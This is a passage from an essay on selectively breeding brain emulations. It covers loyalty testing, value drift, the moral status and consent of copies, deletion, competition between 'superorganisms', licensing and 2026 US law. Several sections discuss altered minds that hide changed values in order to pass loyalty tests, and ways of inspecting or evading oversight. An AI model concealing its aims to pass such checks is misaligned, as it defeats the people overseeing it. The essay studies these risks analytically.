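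Recording every simulated cell may be no more reliable as a test of loyalty, because staff who cannot find intelligence in the recordings probably cannot find loyalty in them either. They might get round this by recording unaltered copies lying and telling the truth, then looking for the same patterns in the variants. But an alteration that changed how a mind thinks might also change those patterns.

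Rejecting every variant that fails a loyalty test selects for the ability to pass the test as well as for loyalty. Suppose 100 of a thousand variants have changed values and ten of those can hide the fact. If the test catches the other 90, ten of the remaining 910 are disloyal. If thirty templates were then chosen at random from those 910, there would be about a 28% chance that at least one was disloyal. The real chance could be much higher, because the variants that are best at hiding their aims may also be the ablest.

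Bostrom's *Superintelligence* proposes enhancing a group of emulations in small steps. Less altered copies would check each step for signs of corruption before the rest of the group received it. The original copies would keep watching afterwards and could reverse the changes.

Bostrom admits that the reviewers could check their tests only on minds of existing ability, but would have to apply them to cleverer ones. Small steps and long trials reduce this problem but slow progress. Even then, a subtle flaw might do no visible harm until the group became superintelligent, and by then the original copies might find it hard to make the others revert.

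### Whether values can be separated from ability

All these remedies would be easier if a mind kept its values in one place. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson says he thinks Shulman imagines values roughly this way, as a small, unchanging file that a large mind can easily store and share among all its parts. Hanson doubts that a large mind's values are easy to separate from the rest of it. As its parts adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of effort.

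He was discussing how well large groups of emulations could cooperate, but his objection applies at least as strongly to breeding. People seem to hold their values as a mixture of habits, feelings and ways of noticing things. A mathematician's honesty, for example, may depend partly on the same dislike of loose ends that makes their proofs careful. If so, almost any alteration that changes how the mathematician reasons will also change what they care about, and the magnitude of *ρ* could be well above 0.1. That would make drift more likely, though some of it might be easier to notice, because an alteration that disturbed many habits at once could leave the emulation visibly odd.

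The remedies would be weakened more. There would be no file of values to inspect or to copy from the original into a cleverer descendant. Bostrom mentions using the digital equivalent of psychoactive drugs to adjust an emulation's goals, but a drug that restored compassion might undo some of the improvement in reasoning. Hanson expects a similar trade-off in selecting for loyalty. Genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so he thinks making them even more loyal would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. He may be overestimating that loss, since evolution never selected for loyalty to a group of one's own copies.

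A laboratory could try to select for ability and unchanged values together, but selecting on two linked traits at once can fail. Walsh's lecture gives an example in which two traits are perfectly correlated and breeders select for one and against the other. If the traits were independent, the first would rise by 20 units and the second would fall by 40. Instead, neither changes, because every gene that raises the first also raises the second. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes the general problem as a trade-off, in which selection favors a combination of changes that linked traits cannot make together.

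With a weaker link, the laboratory would still make progress. If it could measure values exactly and allowed no change in them on average, its gain per round would be

*i · σ · a · √(1 − ρ²) − m*

when the ability test is also perfect, so that *a* is 1. Take the earlier example of a thousand variants, in which alterations lower IQ by 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 2. Ignoring values, the laboratory gains 3.5 points per round. Holding them steady costs it almost nothing if the correlation is 0.1, and it still gains 2.6 points if the correlation is 0.5. At 0.9 it loses 0.2 points per round, because the few alterations that leave values alone no longer improve reasoning enough to make up for the average harm.

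## Who would consent, who would compete and who could stop it

The earlier example tests thirteen copies of each of a thousand variants per round. Thirty rounds would use 390,000 copies, although the laboratory needs only one saved state at the end. If each test lasts a hundred hours, the copies live through about 4,450 years in total. About fourteen in fifteen variants are less able than their template, and some are confused or distressed.

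### Whether the copies would matter morally

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. They think consciousness depends on the computation a system performs, whether it runs on cells or silicon. They also think that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, so a thousand identical copies in pain would be a thousand times as bad as one. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would experience a full month of misery in 43 minutes of real time.

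Other philosophers think consciousness requires biology. If they are right, an emulated mathematician could prove theorems, and beg the staff to stop a test, while feeling nothing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, find it hard to see how science could ever rule this out. They still think it reasonable to give an emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having interests that matter. On current evidence, they think it unreasonable to put the chance that its interests are comparable to a human's below 1%. An airline would not be allowed to impose even a 1% risk of that kind of harm on its passengers. For 390,000 copies, a 1% chance gives an expected toll of 3,900 minds, though either all of the copies would matter or none would.

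Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his advice to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example of pinching an emulated mouse's tail, which would then be as cruel as pinching a real mouse's. Applied to people, this rule would forbid most of a breeding programme, because no ethics committee would approve brain alterations that usually harm the patient and are meant to benefit somebody else. Restoring a saved state only partly answers this objection, because it gives the laboratory an undamaged mathematician without helping the damaged one.

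### What to do with the failures

Under Sandberg's rule, if it is wrong to switch off a brain-damaged person, it is also wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. He feared that researchers might therefore end up with many emulated "patients" who used expensive computers and had no realistic hope of a cure.

A breeding programme would soon produce more copies than a laboratory could keep running. Running all 390,000 at human speed would take 390 times the hardware of a laboratory that can run a thousand. The staff could instead store the copies and wake each one for about nine hours a year, which would occupy only 390 of the laboratory's thousand places. Hospitals have no precedent for deciding whether that would be a life or a long coma with interruptions.

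Storing the rejected emulations without ever waking them would cost even less. But Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve much, since someone has to guarantee that nobody will ever delete them. The laboratory would also still have created all those minds knowing what it was going to do to them. It couldn't make amends by giving the selected emulations wonderful lives, because benefiting one person doesn't make up for wronging another.

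### What the original can agree to

Suppose the mathematician agrees to everything the evening before the first round. An unaltered copy wakes the next morning with the same memories and the same opinion, so the agreement seems to hold for that copy about as well as yesterday's promise holds for anyone. It seems less secure for the copies the laboratory alters, because one may be unable to follow an explanation of where it is, and another may understand but no longer agree to be deleted on Friday.

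People who volunteer for medical trials can withdraw at any time, and there seems to be no good reason to give the second of these copies a weaker right. The confused copy is more like a patient who left instructions before losing the capacity to decide. But such instructions usually concern the patient's own care, while the copy's would authorise using it up for research.

Bradley and Saad explore consent through a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers repeatedly alter, test and erase her until she is safe and useful. Emma starts as an incoherent average of thousands of scanned brains, so she cannot consent beforehand to the process that makes her able to consent. A lineage that starts from one scanned adult avoids this problem in the first round, but the problem returns later because the template that consents to the twentieth round is a product of the previous nineteen.

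Their other objections apply from the start. Consent has to be informed, but loyalty tests work only if the copies don't know which situations are staged. Someone who consents now may not consent after their mind changes drastically. People rightly demand better evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from someone having routine treatment.

If a laboratory asked every winner whether it still agreed and used only those that did, it would also be selecting for agreement, and after enough rounds it would have bred minds that say yes. Bostrom and Shulman therefore treat informed consent as necessary but not reliably sufficient. They worry that one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also propose that a new mind should be likely to approve of having been created, and that nobody should create a mind likely to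 be miserable, even if it would approve.

They also suggest letting an earlier saved version of the emulation veto a change after seeing its effects, but the veto would come too late for the variant already changed.

### Views on which deletion is not death

Some people would volunteer, believing that they were not agreeing to die. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, rather than remaining the same individual. If he is right, deleting a copy made last night while another copy from the same saved state carries on might be no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking.

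Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person survived, and slightly fewer thought the person died. Shulman points out that the survey asked only about a successor, whereas a deleted copy leaves behind something more like a twin. He adds that a person could accept deletion without holding an unusual view of identity. If a soldier would die for her country, her copies might do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects.

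The comparison with a forgotten evening works best for short-lived, unaltered copies. A copy deleted after a month of studying geometry loses that month, including any friendships it made. A variant with new feelings or aims loses more, because no surviving copy shares them. So these views are least reassuring about the variants, which selection creates to find out how they differ. They also concern only death, not what a copy suffers before it, such as a month of terror.

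### Why willing lineages might win

Shulman thinks competition would favour emulations that accept deletion, whatever philosophers conclude about it. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to further the group's aims. Such a group could experiment freely, since failed copies would accept being replaced instead of trying to escape. If its discoveries worked only on its own members, rivals could not use them, and its lead would grow.

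A superorganism would also have less need of patents and courts to protect its investment in improved emulations. An improved emulation is a file, and anyone who copies the file gets the improved worker. Shulman expects the temptation to pirate emulations to be much greater than with today's software, because emulated labour would make up a far larger share of business costs. Even without piracy, the improved workers could ruin the investment by copying themselves whenever they could find work. This would drive their wages down to the cost of hardware, leaving little to pay for the experiments. Members of a superorganism would refrain from doing this because they want the group to profit.

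Loyalty offers little protection against theft, however. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping. They also note that exact copies would let an attacker experiment until he found a psychological weakness, then use it against every other copy. A thief with one saved state of the mathematician could try a thousand lies, restoring that state after each failure to erase the memory of it.

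The third advantage comes from wages. Suppose it costs $1 an hour to rent the hardware for one emulation, and competition has pushed an ordinary emulation's earnings down to the same amount. By the earlier estimate, a lineage that always works from its best saved state gets 2.4 times as much done, so it can pay up to $2.40 an hour. As it rents more machines, the price rises above $1, and emulations that insist on living through their tired hours can no longer afford to run.

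### Contracts instead of loyalty

Hanson thinks ordinary property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of this. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggests that an emulation could set the terms of a copy's life before making the copy. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay for itself. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and they managed without sharing one another's values.

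Hanson accepts that selection would favour emulations that take such deals peacefully, but doing so requires much less than devotion to a group. A superorganism would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving its members. Once courts enforce those rights, using them among copies of one person costs little more.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary work, where the copy starts life identical to the person who signed, but less so for breeding, where the laboratory alters the copy after the signing. An altered copy might find the terms monstrous, and a court would have to decide whether they still applied. But Shulman's solution has the same weakness, because an alteration can remove a copy's willingness to be deleted as easily as any other value.

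Both men also tend to assume that a copy's objections would be an obstacle, but an owner who controls the hardware can delete a copy whether or not it objects. Willingness is therefore a large advantage only where law or conscience protects unwilling copies. Where emulations have no rights, a ruthless owner could experiment just as freely on copies who never consented.

### Who would go first

Supporters of breeding emulations have worried about who would volunteer. Early scanning will destroy the brain and may well fail, so it will attract people with a high tolerance for risk. Those who then run selection on themselves must also be comfortable creating many psychologically broken copies. Both conditions seem likely to exclude cautious people, and every descendant would start with the temperament of the person who was scanned.

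One suggestion was to begin with the frozen brains of people who had paid for preservation after death, since they would not be giving up a healthy life. A project could also recruit dying people, who could accept a risky scan without being reckless. With enough volunteers it could choose the careful ones, and Shulman recommends shaping the character of early emulations in this way. These measures address the worry that only reckless people would accept the scan, but volunteers must also accept the breeding. Anyone horrified by what it would do to their copies will refuse, so the project will select for people who are not horrified by it.

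The supporters saw one small reason for hope, which was that people keen on uploading their own brains at the time often also worried about the safety of advanced AI. That overlap may not last once uploading is a business.

### Agreement, licences and monopoly

Going slowly or stopping early limits value drift only if everyone able to run a programme agrees to it. If ten laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a limit, the chance that all ten did would be 35%. With two laboratories, it would be 81%. This is the main argument for giving one organisation a monopoly on emulation, or for licensing very few.

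A licensing authority would have to know what was happening inside other people's computers. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including private machines. They suggest a digital inspector that reports whether it found a crime and then discards its memory of everything else. Punishment would be harder, because the threat of prison or deletion does not deter a member of a superorganism. Penalties might have to target the group's aims or its creators instead. A group spread over several countries could also survive action by any one country.

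Hanson has doubted that strict controls could hold. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), the bioethicist James Hughes argued for limits on copying, laws against drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule reserving 30% of each emulation's processing time for its own enrichment. Hanson replied that keeping wages well above the cost of hardware would require population controls far harsher than China's, which would prevent most emulations from existing. He added that the further regulation pushed wages up, the more people would gain by evading it, and he could hardly imagine it raising wages to more than ten times the unregulated level.

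Breeding might be easier to police than copying, at least at first. At 20,000 chips per emulation, the 2026 estimate given earlier, a breeding laboratory running a thousand copies would need 20 million chips. That is a fifth of the world's forecast supply for the end of 2027, and too many to hide. If each emulation needed only a thousandth as many chips, the same laboratory would need 20,000, and inspectors would have far more places to search.

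The argument against a monopoly is that its owner might do more harm than the accidents it prevents. Shulman describes how a government could copy one loyal saved state billions of times to staff its army, police and civil service, with a watcher for each remaining resident. It could use the copies to uphold a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent tyranny. The supporters of a monopoly recognised that anyone who feared bad rulers more than careless laboratories would disagree.

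Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tentatively favour open research on brain emulation. They think open technology would be safer if the machines that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure.

### Countries that abstain

A national ban could also leave a country far behind economically. Shulman thinks an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times as large after a year, while a country that had banned emulations would have grown by a few per cent. He expects such countries to drop their bans or fall under the influence of countries that never had one, perhaps by force.

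He also thinks superorganisms would be more willing to fight. If a first strike destroyed the enemy but retaliation killed 90% of the attacker's population, people who value their own lives would see this as a catastrophe, while a superorganism could treat the losses like routine deletions and restore its members on captured hardware.

The argument about growth applies mostly to a ban on all emulations. A country could allow unmodified copies and forbid only breeding. It would then lose only what selection adds, which is little if Hanson is right that the set of useful tweaks is limited, and a great deal if selection raises intelligence quickly. A ban on breeding would therefore be easiest to maintain if selection adds little, which is also when the ban is least needed.

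Bradley and Saad say that fear of less scrupulous rivals is partly self-fulfilling, because each developer who acts on it gives the others more to fear. They think the leader has a special duty not to start such a race. Shulman's remedy is a treaty enforced by teams containing copies from every side. The teams could search anywhere, but they would send only short public messages and regularly return to a saved state so that they couldn't leak secrets. If this worked on a large enough scale, it would produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority able to control competition everywhere, and the objection to monopoly would apply again.

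### The law in 2026

No law or official proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to regulate brain emulations by name, but some American AI laws and bills would probably cover them by accident. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded software programs and all machines from its legal definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill still pending in June 2026, defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". If passed, it would declare all such systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, so an emulation in Ohio could not own the resources Hanson's contracts would give it.

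The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or introduced laws of this kind. None of the laws has an expiry date or requires a review if the science changes. The essay recommends adding one or the other.

The scan itself may get more protection. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that this year's state bills on neural data generally require companies to get a person's consent before processing the data. Under such a rule, a laboratory might need the mathematician's permission to turn a scan into an emulation, but it would not need the emulation's permission for anything the laboratory did next.
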